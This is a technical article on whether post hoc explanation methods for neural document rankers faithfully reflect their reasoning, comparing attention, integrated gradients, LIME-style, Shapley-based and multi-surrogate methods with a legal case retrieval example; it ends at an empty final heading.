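# Faithfulness of post hoc explanations for neural document ranking models

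## What a ranking explanation claims and what makes it faithful

A search system scores each document for a query and lists the documents from the highest score down. Older systems computed that score with a formula a person could work through by hand. Many current systems use a neural ranker for at least the final ordering. A neural ranker is a neural network with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a document ranks where it does. Researchers have therefore developed post hoc explanation methods, which compute an explanation after training for a model whose design does not supply one. The result is usually a rationale, a handful of words or sentences marked in the document as the reason for its score or rank.

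An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model used to reach its output. An explanation can look sensible and still be unfaithful. Judging faithfulness requires knowing how the ranker produces the list and which fact about the list the explanation addresses.

### From query to ranked list

Ranking usually runs in two stages because neural rankers, though more accurate, are too slow to run on a whole collection. A faster formula first selects perhaps a thousand candidates, and a neural ranker then puts them in order.

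The standard cheap formula is BM25. It adds up one number for each query word that occurs in the document:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length in the collection, and k₁ and b are constants, commonly set near 1.2 and 0.75. The factor idf(t) is larger for rarer words. One common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) for a word that occurs in n of N documents. In a collection of 100,000 judgments, a word like "dashcam" that occurs in 50 of them would have a weight of about 7.6, and "stole", in 20,000 of them, about 1.6. Each further occurrence of a word in a document adds less to the score. With these constants, in a document of average length, one occurrence gives the fraction a value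 of 1, three give 1.57 and ten give 1.96. The fraction is smaller for longer documents, since long texts repeat words anyway. At twice the average length, three occurrences give only 1.29.

Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, note that researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable, meaning that a person can trace its workings. A BM25 score is a sum, and the terms of that sum fully explain it. But BM25 matches only literal words, so a judgment that uses only the phrase "driving recorder" scores nothing for the query word "dashcam".

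The second stage is often a cross-encoder, a ranker that reads the query and one document together as a single input. Nogueira and Cho set out the pattern in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), using BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. BM25 fetched 1,000 passages per query. For each passage, they joined the query, cut to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), to the passage text, with a total limit of 512 tokens. BERT turned this sequence into a vector, from which one further layer computed the probability that the passage was relevant. They then ranked the passages by that probability. On MS MARCO, a collection of real users' search queries with human relevance labels, mean reciprocal rank rose from 16.7 for untuned BM25 to 36.5. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten positions, and is multiplied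 by 100 here. These scores are now dated, but the arrangement is still in use. The literature-search pipeline in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) ends in a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO.

The alternative is a bi-encoder, which computes separate vectors for the query and the document and then compares them. The system can store its document vectors in advance, so search is fast. A cross-encoder has to process every query-document pair from scratch, but it can use interactions between every query token and every document token (*Enhancing Retrieval Performance*, 2024). As a result, the amount a sentence adds to a document's score can change with the query and the surrounding sentences, so a highlight computed for one query may not apply to another.

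Two measures recur in this field. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) rates a list against human relevance grades. It divides each document's grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If a ranker lists three documents with grades 2, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. The best order reaches 2.63, so NDCG is 0.95. Kendall's tau ignores grades and compares two orders. It is the number of document pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in different orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical lists get 1 and reversed lists get −1.

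A simpler model can score well against human relevance grades without matching the neural ranker's ordering. Say documents A and B are equally relevant and C and D are irrelevant. If the neural ranker lists A, B, C, D and the simpler model lists B, A, D, C, both have a perfect NDCG of 1, but Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A simpler model meant to be read in place of the neural one, as a surrogate, therefore needs to agree with the ranker (fidelity).

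### A theft, an earlier theft and a few highlighted sentences

Legal case retrieval is the task of finding earlier cases that are relevant to a new one. According to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), missing a relevant case has serious consequences, and benchmark scores are notoriously low. Lawyers in common law systems such as Canada's rely on precedents to support their arguments, and *A Reproducibility Study of Graph-Based Legal Case Retrieval* (2025) points out that civil law systems also need them to treat similar cases consistently. The query is usually a full description of the facts of the case at hand, which practitioners write before they search, according to *Improving Legal Case Retrieval with Brain Signals* (2024).

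In a constructed example, a lawyer's client is accused of smashing the side window of a parked car at night and taking a dashcam. The lawyer submits these facts as her query. The ranker puts case A first, an earlier judgment against a man who broke the window of a parked van, took a navigation device from the dashboard and later confessed. The system highlights three sentences in case A, one each for the broken window, the theft and the confession. Case B, ranked second, is based on a real judgment from the corpus of the brain-signals study. In that case, someone broke the glass of a car one morning in May 2015 and stole a white satchel.

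Other people besides her will read the highlights. Interviews with Chinese lawyers in *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) show that senior lawyers review a precedent report to decide what to accept and how to proceed, and judges sometimes receive such a report with the submissions. These readers have good reason to check. A judge must tell a leading authority from a case that is only superficially similar, a distinction that *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark for judicial tasks, includes in its precedent task. The case may also no longer be good law, which the three highlighted sentences would not show. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeal courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

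One standard for a proper reason comes from *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which used human labels for three kinds of sentence: a key circumstance, a constitutive element of the crime, and a focus of dispute. Yu, Chen and colleagues also wanted reasons against a match. In one of their pairs, both defendants had forged identity cards, but one case also involved smuggling people across a border and a dispute over joint crime, so the annotators marked the pair as a partial match. By that standard, the highlights on case A are one-sided because none of them marks a difference from the dashcam theft.

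Courts must also give their own reasons. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) cites the Brazilian constitution, under which a judicial decision without reasons is void, and argues that post hoc explanation cannot meet this kind of duty. It can show why a model produced an output, but not which official acts give a legal text its force. He writes mainly about legislation but extends the argument to case law, and it seems right for the theft example. The highlights cannot show a court why case A is an authority. They can show the lawyer what the ranker relied on, so that she can decide whether relying on it was sensible, but only if they are faithful.

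In some systems, document length alone can show that an explanation is false. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), an entry to an annual legal retrieval competition, reports that case documents typically run to 4,000 to 10,000 words, while the BERT ranker above accepted 512 tokens. If a system cuts off the rest, a highlight in the removed text is false, however apt it looks, because the ranker never processed that text. Other systems split a case into paragraphs and combine the results, so the explanation must also cover the combining step.

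### "Why is this document here?" is three questions

The lawyer may be asking why case A got a high score, why it ranks above case B, or why the whole list looks as it does. The field's two main surveys, one by Saha and colleagues and the other *Explainable Information Retrieval* by Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), classify the corresponding explanations as pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

A correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another. Suppose for a moment that the ranker's score were a plain sum of contributions from sentences, with these invented values:

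| What the sentence reports | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a vehicle's window | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| The object taken | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Confession (A) or repeated thefts (B) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score | 5.3 | 4.6 |

The broken window accounts for most of case A's score, so a pointwise explanation should highlight it. But case B also has a broken window, which adds slightly more to its score. Case A ranks above case B because the object taken was a device fixed in the vehicle, not a bag. If the lawyer reads the pointwise highlight as the reason for the order, she will misunderstand why case A ranks higher.

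This is a practical concern when scores are nearly tied. Anand and colleagues list the top five results for the query "can you do yoga from a chair", with scores of 9.37, 9.34, 9.31, 9.31 and 9.29. All five texts mention both chairs and yoga, including the fourth, a buying guide for yoga ball chairs. Highlighting "chair" and "yoga" might explain any one of the scores well, but it could hardly explain gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 between them.

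Listwise explanations have the opposite problem, since they can match the list closely and still get a particular pair wrong. Saha and colleagues describe one form that combines BM25 with a list of extra terms. When BM25 is given those terms instead of the query, it should roughly reproduce the neural ranker's list. For the theft query, the terms might be "car", "window", "night" and "steal". A list of ten documents contains 45 pairs. If BM25 reverses only one of them, Kendall's tau is 43/45, or about 0.96, which is close agreement, but the reversed pair may be case A and case B.

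### Faithful or merely convincing

Researchers apply different standards when they call text a "rationale". Saha and colleagues define a rationale as a short extract on which the model makes the same prediction as on the full text, so checking one requires running the model. The rationale labels that Yu and colleagues used mark sentences with a certain legal role, which an annotator can identify without running a ranker.

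Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its usual terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on reasons that lawyers wrote will produce fluent reasons for citing case A even if the ranker put case A first because of a shared court letterhead. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. This seems right, because an implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

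Asking people whether a rationale looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Agreement with human-marked sentences also fails as a test, because a ranker can be wrong, and a faithful explanation of a wrong ranking will not match what a competent annotator would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out measuring how well users perform with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight was a false account of how the model worked.

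What can one test instead? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests in use, and they were careful not to endorse them all:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method that gives different accounts of two such models is then unfaithful. For rankers this looks too strong, since two networks could return the same lists by different computations.
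- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If changing the defendant's initials in case A leaves the score alone, the highlights should stay put as well.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Highlighting depends on this one, as do the tests that delete highlighted text and watch the score.

The table of invented values relied on the third assumption, which may not hold for a cross-encoder. For example, "navigation device" might add to the score only when a vehicle appears elsewhere in the text. If so, no single number for that sentence is correct.

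Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so on some inputs it must deviate from the model's reasoning, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. They propose instead to assess the degree to which a method is faithful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The lawyer would learn more from knowing how often a method's highlights are faithful to this ranker on theft cases than from a verdict on the method in general. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal criteria for such a statement as an open challenge.

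### Dependence and mechanism

A highlight on the sentence about the van's window can imply two things, and readers tend not to separate them. The first is that the ranker's output depends on this sentence, so the score or rank would have changed if the sentence had been absent or different. The second is that the ranker works the way the highlight suggests, here by recognising that both defendants broke into a parked vehicle to steal from it.

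A claim about mechanism can be false even when the evidence for dependence is excellent. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, who removed ordinary words from documents one at a time and recorded how a BERT ranker's score changed. The score depended on only a few tokens in each document, many of them exact repeats of query words and others closely related in meaning. *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) likewise interprets the early work on such rankers as evidence that exact term matching plays an important role. So the sentence about the van may well have raised case A's score through the words "window" and "parked" rather than through the facts of the theft.

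A similar problem arises when language models answer questions and cite retrieved documents. A model that already has "Berlin" stored from training may give that answer for the capital of Germany and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct but misreports where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a faithfully cited document both to support the statement and to have a causal effect on it. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. That figure concerns generated answers and does not carry over to rankers. The causal requirement also applies to rankers, but it shows only that the output depends on the document or sentence, which may affect the answer or score in a way no reader would guess from the citation or highlight.

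The claim the lawyer needs depends on what she wants to do. To find out whether the ranker relied on boilerplate in case A, she needs only dependence. She relies on mechanism if she concludes from the highlights that the ranker matches thefts by how the thief got in and what he took, and stops searching because any closer precedent would already be on her list. If the ranker was matching words, the best precedent may be far below case B because it describes a "driving recorder" taken through a "quarter light".

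## Producing a highlighted rationale

To highlight sentences in case A, a system first gives each part of the judgment a score for its contribution to the output, called a feature attribution, and then marks the highest-scoring parts. How many to mark depends more on the reader than on the ranker. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) kept the top eight words when they compared methods in *Rank-LIME*. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025) kept seven in *RankSHAP*, arguing that people cannot take in many more.

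Before any method can run, someone has to decide what counts as a part of the input, which output to explain, and what should replace any part the method removes.

### Parts, outputs and replacements

The part is usually a word. Both papers just named treat a document as a bag of words, a record of which words occur but not their order. Removing "window" removes every "window" in the judgment, so one number covers both the window the thief broke and the window a witness looked through. Sentences suit a lawyer better, and most methods need less computation with them because a judgment has fewer sentences than words.

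Some rankers take numeric features, such as the BM25 score of a title, instead of text. Much of the evidence on ranking attributions comes from these models. An attribution to a numeric feature can be shown as a bar in a chart, but it doesn't identify any words to highlight.

The output can be a score, a rank, the gap between two documents or the order of a whole list. Scores are easier to work with than ranks. If case A leads case B by 5.3 to 4.6, a deletion that lowers case A's score by 0.6 does not change its rank, but one that lowers it by 0.8 moves it below case B. A method that records only ranks would miss the effect of the first deletion. *TRIVEA* (2023), a visual tool for explaining rankers, uses scores for a related reason. An edit to the top document can raise or lower its score, but its rank can only stay the same or get worse, which distorts any estimate of the edit's effect.

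How a method removes a word is the easiest choice to overlook. It can delete the word, blank it out, or swap in a value from other documents, and each option gives a different comparison. Some methods compare the whole document with a reference document. Chowdhury and colleagues report that when Fernando and colleagues tried several reference values on neural rankers, the attributions for the same query showed little correlation. Saha and colleagues describe experiments on three neural rankers in which no single reference document gave the best explanations for all three. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the baseline used to compute it.

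### Attention weights

A cross-encoder such as BERT already contains numbers that look like attributions. In an attention layer, the network updates each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens:

$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i a_i=1$$

Shading the words of the judgment by their weights aᵢ is easy but can mislead, because the weight is only one factor in the product. If the vector vᵢ is close to zero, or later layers make no use of it, a weight of 0.6 contributes almost nothing to the score.

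Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such heatmaps on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer near the output. Their tasks included sentiment classification, diagnosis from medical notes and question answering. The attention weights mostly correlated weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. With the rest of the network held fixed, randomly shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output. For many inputs, they could also construct very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two conflicting heatmaps fit the same output, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

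Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, so weights constructed for one input at a time may be weights the network would never produce. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first. In their own tests, they trained whole networks with all attention weights equal. On some datasets these did about as well as the originals, so attention could explain little there. They also trained networks to copy the original predictions with attention as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights for one input at a time, and the resulting weights diverged less. Finally, they gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context, and the original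 weights helped it more.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention can carry real information about a task, but not that a heatmap can be assumed faithful without a test. Neither paper tested document rankers, and the case for reading attention in a cross-encoder is weaker still. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each, which makes 144 possible heatmaps per input, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "window" also contains information from other tokens, so a weight on that position reflects more than that word.

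### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when an input number changes slightly. It fails as a direct measure of attribution when an input's effect has levelled off. Suppose a score rises by 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, although the input accounts for the whole rise.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore averaged the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

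$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Along the path from 0 to 2 in the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full increase in the output.

For a cross-encoder, F is the relevance score and the inputs are the vectors that represent the tokens. The steps are:

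1. Choose a baseline, for example zeros in place of every document token, with the query left intact.
2. Compute the gradient at evenly spaced points between the baseline and the real document. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points sufficient.
3. Average the gradients, multiply by the difference from the baseline, and add up the results within each token's vector to get one number per token.

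The token attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), so if case A scores 5.3 and the blank version scores 0.4, they add up to 4.9. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but the attributions can have the correct total and still be divided wrongly among the tokens. Most points on the path also correspond to no text, since no token in the vocabulary lies halfway between "window" and zero.

The method extends easily to pairs of documents. The difference between the scores of cases A and B also has gradients, so a system can attribute it to tokens in both documents. A rank has no useful gradient because it changes only in jumps.

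### Fitting a simple model to edited copies

A firm that rents its search system from a vendor may have no access to the model's gradients, but it can still submit edited documents and record their scores. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) applies this idea to classifiers. It makes many copies of a document with random words removed, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, using the coefficients as attributions. Adapting LIME to ranking requires deciding which output the linear model should predict.

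LIRME, an early adaptation, predicts the score itself. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, give the quantity that it minimises:

$$\sum_{j} k(d_j',d)\,\big(g(d_j')-s(d_j')\big)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1,\qquad k(d_j',d)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{dist}(d_j',d)^2}{h}\right)$$

Here s(d′ⱼ) is the ranker's score for an edited copy, g is the linear model and θ its coefficients. The factor k gives more weight to copies close to the original, and the last term pushes most coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

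EXS, by Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, keeps LIME's classifier form and converts each score into a probability that the edited copy d′ is relevant. The user can choose among three conversions, where R is the ranker's score, d₁ the top document and dₖ the document at rank k:

- Top-k binary: the probability is 1 if R(q,d′) is greater than R(q,dₖ), and otherwise 0.
- Score-based: the probability is 1 − (R(q,d₁) − R(q,d′))/R(q,d₁), capped at 1.
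- Rank-based: the probability is 1 − rank(d′)/k if the copy scores above dₖ, and otherwise 0.

The score-based formula simplifies to R(q,d′)/R(q,d₁), so it works only for positive scores. If the top score is −2, a worse copy scoring −4 would get a "probability" of 2. Many neural rankers output negative scores, which need rescaling first.

To explain why case A ranks above case B, EXS sets k to case B's rank. Suppose the parts are the three sentences in case A from the earlier table, worth 4.0 for the window, 0.9 for the object taken and 0.4 for the confession. Of the eight possible subsets, only two score above case B's 4.6: all three sentences together, with 5.3, and the window with the object, with 4.9. The window and the object are therefore both necessary, and the confession makes no difference. EXS would weight the window and the object about equally, even though case B has a broken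 window too, because it edits case A and leaves case B intact. Removing the window sentence from both cases would widen the gap slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8. EXS thus explains what keeps case A above case B as it stands, but a lawyer distinguishing precedents usually wants to know how the two cases differ for the ranker.

The evidence for EXS is anecdotal. Singh and Anand used 2,000 edited copies per explanation and showed results for the query "rail strikes" on a news collection. The explanation for the top document listed "unrest" and "walkouts" in its favour and "jimmy" against it. These words look sensible, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

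The LIRME paper measured correctness by checking whether the method's top words were frequent in relevant documents, and found at most 30% agreement. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage call this definition unjustifiable because nobody knows whether the ranker had learned to use those frequencies. They tested LIRME and EXS on tree-based rankers, where the features that decide a score can be read from the path through the tree. EXS was more accurate for single decision trees and LIRME for LambdaMART, which combines many trees. Both were poor at putting the features in the right order of importance. The rankers used numeric features, so the result does not carry over directly to cross-encoders, but it does show that both methods can be wrong when checked against a known answer. Saha and colleagues add that small edits to a document can substantially change the explanations from both methods.

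RankLIME, by Chowdhury and colleagues, fits its linear model to the whole list. It edits the query and documents together, records the new ranking, and looks for word weights that reproduce it. Kendall's tau and NDCG change in jumps and cannot be used directly to fit the weights, so RankLIME uses smooth approximations of such measures. To keep the edited texts realistic, it estimates from 1,000 training documents which words tend to occur together and changes their frequencies accordingly.

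To measure fidelity, Chowdhury and colleagues ranked ten documents by the explanation's word weights and compared the result with the ranker's list. Over 50 queries with a BERT ranker, RankLIME's average Kendall's tau was 0.47, against 0.42 for the best version of EXS and 0.19 for random weights. A tau of 0.47 means that about 33 of the 45 document pairs are in the same order in both lists. Even for BM25, whose score is a sum over query words, RankLIME reached only 0.61. Part of the loss must therefore come from the fitting and the linear form, not from the complexity of neural rankers.

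### Shapley values and redundant words

Judgments repeat themselves. If case A describes the theft in the facts and again in the reasoning, deleting either passage may barely affect the score. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players, handle repetition in a definite way. Treat each part of the document as a player and let v(S) be the ranker's output when only the parts in S are present. With n parts in the set N, part i receives

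$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average amount by which the output changes when part i joins, taken over every order in which the parts could arrive.

Suppose a document contains two redundant terms, "dashcam" and "dashboard camera". The score is 0.10 with neither, 0.80 with either one alone and 0.85 with both. If "dashcam" is added first, it raises the score by 0.70. If it is added second, it raises the score by only 0.05. Its average contribution over the two orders is 0.375, and "dashboard camera" gets the same by symmetry. Together they account for 0.75, the full difference between 0.85 and 0.10. Yet deleting one term from the document containing both lowers the score by only 0.05.

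Both numbers are correct. The 0.05 is the drop when this term alone is removed, while the 0.375 is its fair share of what the two terms achieve together. A reader would be wrong to expect a large drop because the bar for "dashcam" is tall, or to conclude from the small drop that the ranker ignores dashcams.

Integrated gradients can split the credit in the same way. Let x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1 as the two terms fade in, with the score

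$$0.10+0.70x_1+0.70x_2-0.65x_1x_2$$

which matches the four values above. The gradient for x₁ at the full document is 0.05, like the deletion. Its average along the path from the baseline is 0.375, like the Shapley value.

When several sentences repeat the same evidence, sharing credit among them can rank them below a sentence with less important evidence. Suppose five sentences mention the broken window, any one of them is enough to raise the score by 0.75, and a sixth sentence about the navigation device adds 0.30 on its own. Each window sentence gets 0.15, so the device sentence is the top highlight, although the window raises the score more than twice as much. Grouping the five sentences into one part would reverse the order, so the choice of parts can decide what the lawyer sees.

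Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset, which means over a billion versions of a 30-sentence judgment. KernelSHAP, the usual shortcut, samples subsets and fits a linear model like LIME's. It uses weights that would give the exact Shapley values if the fit covered every subset. For m parts, a version that keeps z of them has the weight

$$\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{z}\,z\,(m-z)}$$

When Shapley values are estimated for a 20-sentence document, a version that keeps one sentence has a weight of 0.05, the same as one that keeps 19, while a version that keeps ten has a weight of about one millionth. LIME's weights favour versions close to the original document, whereas Shapley estimates also depend on how the ranker behaves on short fragments that it probably never saw in training.

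### One mask for every document

Pointwise attributions can highlight something that every document on a list shares, like the broken window in cases A and B. RankingSHAP, by Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, addresses this by hiding the same features in every document at once:

1. Choose a set of features to keep.
2. In every document on the list, replace the other features with values from a sample of background data.
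3. Let the ranker order the altered documents.
4. Compute Kendall's tau between the new order and the original one, and use it as v(S) in the Shapley formula.

A feature gets a high value if the original order depends on it. The last step can also use another measure, such as the change in one document's position.

Heuss and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated talent search. They wrote the ranker themselves, so they knew its rules. It scores each candidate by adding skills, experience and a normalised grade. It multiplies the score by 0.1 for candidates who lack the job requirements, unless they attended one favoured university. It multiplies the score by 0.7 for candidates from a disfavoured university. Five queries, with three or four candidates each, triggered different rules. The comparison methods were ordinary pointwise SHAP and a greedy method that selects at most two features.

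In one query, every candidate met the requirements, so that feature could not affect the order. RankingSHAP and the greedy method gave it a value at or near zero, but pointwise SHAP still rated it highly because failing to meet the requirements would cut any candidate's score to a tenth. In another query, a candidate from the disfavoured university had the best raw total, 2.27, but the penalty reduced it to 1.59 and put the candidate third of four. Only RankingSHAP gave the university more weight in this query than in an ordinary one. It was also the only method to do so when candidates came from countries with different grading scales. All the methods detected the favoured university.

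This is good evidence that a listwise question needs a listwise method, but weaker evidence about neural rankers, since the simulation has five features and five short lists. Heuss and colleagues also ran larger benchmarks on tree-based rankers with 46 and 136 numeric features. On average, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features within 0.1 and 0.7 ranks of their reference positions, compared with 1.2 and 13.2 for the better of two RankLIME versions. The reference positions came from a Shapley estimate of the same tau-based quantity that RankingSHAP estimates, using 65,536 samples, so the benchmarks mainly show that RankingSHAP approximates its own definition well. Heuss and colleagues also advise caution about the metrics.

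Applying one mask to every document also assumes that documents share features. They share words, but the sentence about the van in case A has no exact counterpart in the other nine cases. Applying one mask to sentences would require common labels, such as "method of entry", on the sentences of every case.

### RankSHAP and its axioms

RankSHAP keeps the Shapley formula but uses a different v(S). Chowdhury and colleagues start from two requirements for a measure of how good a list is. The measure should not fall when a document becomes more relevant, and it should not fall when a more relevant document swaps places with a less relevant one above it. They argue that the measures meeting both requirements are those of the form

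$$V=\sum_{j} g(\text{rel}_j)\,h(j)$$

where g does not decrease with relevance and h does not increase with position j. NDCG belongs to this family, and the experiments use it. Human relevance grades are often missing, so the ranker's own scores can stand in for them. The full list then has an NDCG of 1 by construction, and the attributions describe which words hold the ranker's own order together, especially near the top.

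Four axioms for the attributions follow Shapley's originals:

- **Rank-efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference in V between the list with all features and the list with none.
- **Rank-missingness:** a feature that never changes V gets zero.
- **Rank-symmetry:** two features that always change V by the same amount get equal attributions.
- **Rank-monotonicity:** if a feature adds at least as much to V in one ranker as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first ranker is at least as high.

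For a given V, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude in *RankSHAP* that EXS, RankLIME and RankingSHAP each fail all four. Heuss and colleagues, however, state that RankingSHAP inherits SHAP's axioms, and they seem to be right, because Shapley's theorem applies to any single number computed for each subset, and Kendall's tau is such a number. *RankSHAP* analyzes a linear fit with squared tau as its loss, which is not the published RankingSHAP algorithm. The two methods differ in practice because RankingSHAP uses tau, which treats a swap at positions 1 and 2 like a swap at positions 9 and 10, whereas RankSHAP uses NDCG, which gives more weight to the top.

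The experiments used 250 queries each from MS MARCO and from Robust04, a collection of news articles. Excluding a word removed it from the query as well as from all the documents. Each method had 5,000 samples per explanation, and fidelity was again the Kendall's tau between the ranker's list and a list rebuilt from the top seven words. These are the results for the top ten documents on MS MARCO:

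| Ranker | EXS | RankLIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| BERT | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| T5 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

RankSHAP outperformed the best competitor in every setting, by 25.78% on average. Its fidelity fell as lists grew longer, to 0.39 for BERT with 100 documents. The published RankSHAP figures for BERT are identical on both datasets in all six measurements, as are those for T5. Different queries and documents are very unlikely to produce matching figures, so the Robust04 results need checking before anyone relies on them.

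In a user study, 30 participants saw sets of five passages with a bar chart of word attributions, and tried to put the passages in the ranker's order and guess the query. Their orders reached a Kendall's tau of 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random charts, so people probably relied partly on what they already knew. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the guessed queries scored 0.69 with RankSHAP and 0.58 with RankingSHAP. Chowdhury and colleagues report gains for RankSHAP of 19.1% on ordering and at least 30.9% on guessing the query, but by their own figures its lead over RankingSHAP is about 8% and 19%. The 19.1% matches its lead over RankLIME, which had a tau of 0.47. The study shows that the charts help people anticipate the ranker's order, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued about user performance in general, this does not show that the charts are faithful.

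### Several simple rankers in place of one

A listwise surrogate such as BM25 with extra terms relies on one simple ranker. In *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers*, Lyu and Anand (2023) argue that no single rule accounts for a neural ranker's whole list. Their method, Multiplex, uses three simple rankers. The first counts matching words, and the second gives more weight to matches in early paragraphs. The third compares word meanings using GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context.

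Multiplex treats the list as a set of preferences, each of the form "document i above document j". It takes 200 candidate terms from the documents and samples 500 preferences. For every term t, preference and simple ranker Ψ, it computes Ψ(t,dᵢ) − Ψ(t,dⱼ). A positive result means that this term, in this simple ranker, favours the right document. The results form one table M for each simple ranker, with terms as rows and preferences as columns. Multiplex then looks for a small set of terms that covers as many preferences as possible:

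$$\min_x\; -\sum_{i}\tanh(v_i)+\lVert x\rVert,\qquad v=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\tanh(x^{\top}M_j)$$

The vector x records how strongly each term is selected, and the second part of the sum keeps the selection small. Tanh maps values to between −1 and 1, so a simple ranker with large scores cannot dominate the others. The explanation has at most ten terms.

Lyu and Anand tested Multiplex on three neural rankers and two collections, and reported fidelity gains of 37 to 54 percent over existing methods. They measured fidelity as the share of the ranker's preferences that the explanation reproduces. For BERT on the ClueWeb09 web collection, Multiplex reached 0.88, while an earlier method with a single simple ranker reached 0.63. The original query words alone reached 0.81 with the three simple rankers Multiplex uses, so the selected terms added only 0.07 of the 0.25 gain.

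The scoring rule also favours Multiplex. A preference counts as explained if any of the three simple rankers agrees with it, whereas the earlier method used only one ranker. At least one of three independent coin flips would match a preference with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 0.875, and Multiplex scored between 0.85 and 0.88 over all pairs. Coin flips are not an exact baseline, because real simple rankers tend to agree with one another, but they show how lenient the rule is. When the three rankers disagree about cases A and B, the same explanation would count as explaining either order. The results were better for pairs that BERT separated by a clear margin, at 0.97 and 0.93 on the two collections.

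Even perfect fidelity would not establish that the surrogate and the neural ranker work the same way. Suppose "window" and "glass" appear together in the same seven of ten theft cases. A surrogate based on "window" and one based on "glass" could produce identical lists, and at most one of them could be using the same word as the neural ranker. Fidelity on those ten cases cannot distinguish the two surrogates, so a test would need a case that contains only one of the words. Surrogates built from textbook retrieval principles have the same problem. Lyu and Anand concede that fidelity "might not reflect" a complex model's real logic. They also ran a more direct check by adding the explanation terms to poorly ranked documents. Multiplex's terms raised the ranks most, which is evidence that the rankers respond to those words but does not show how they use them.

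### Choosing a method

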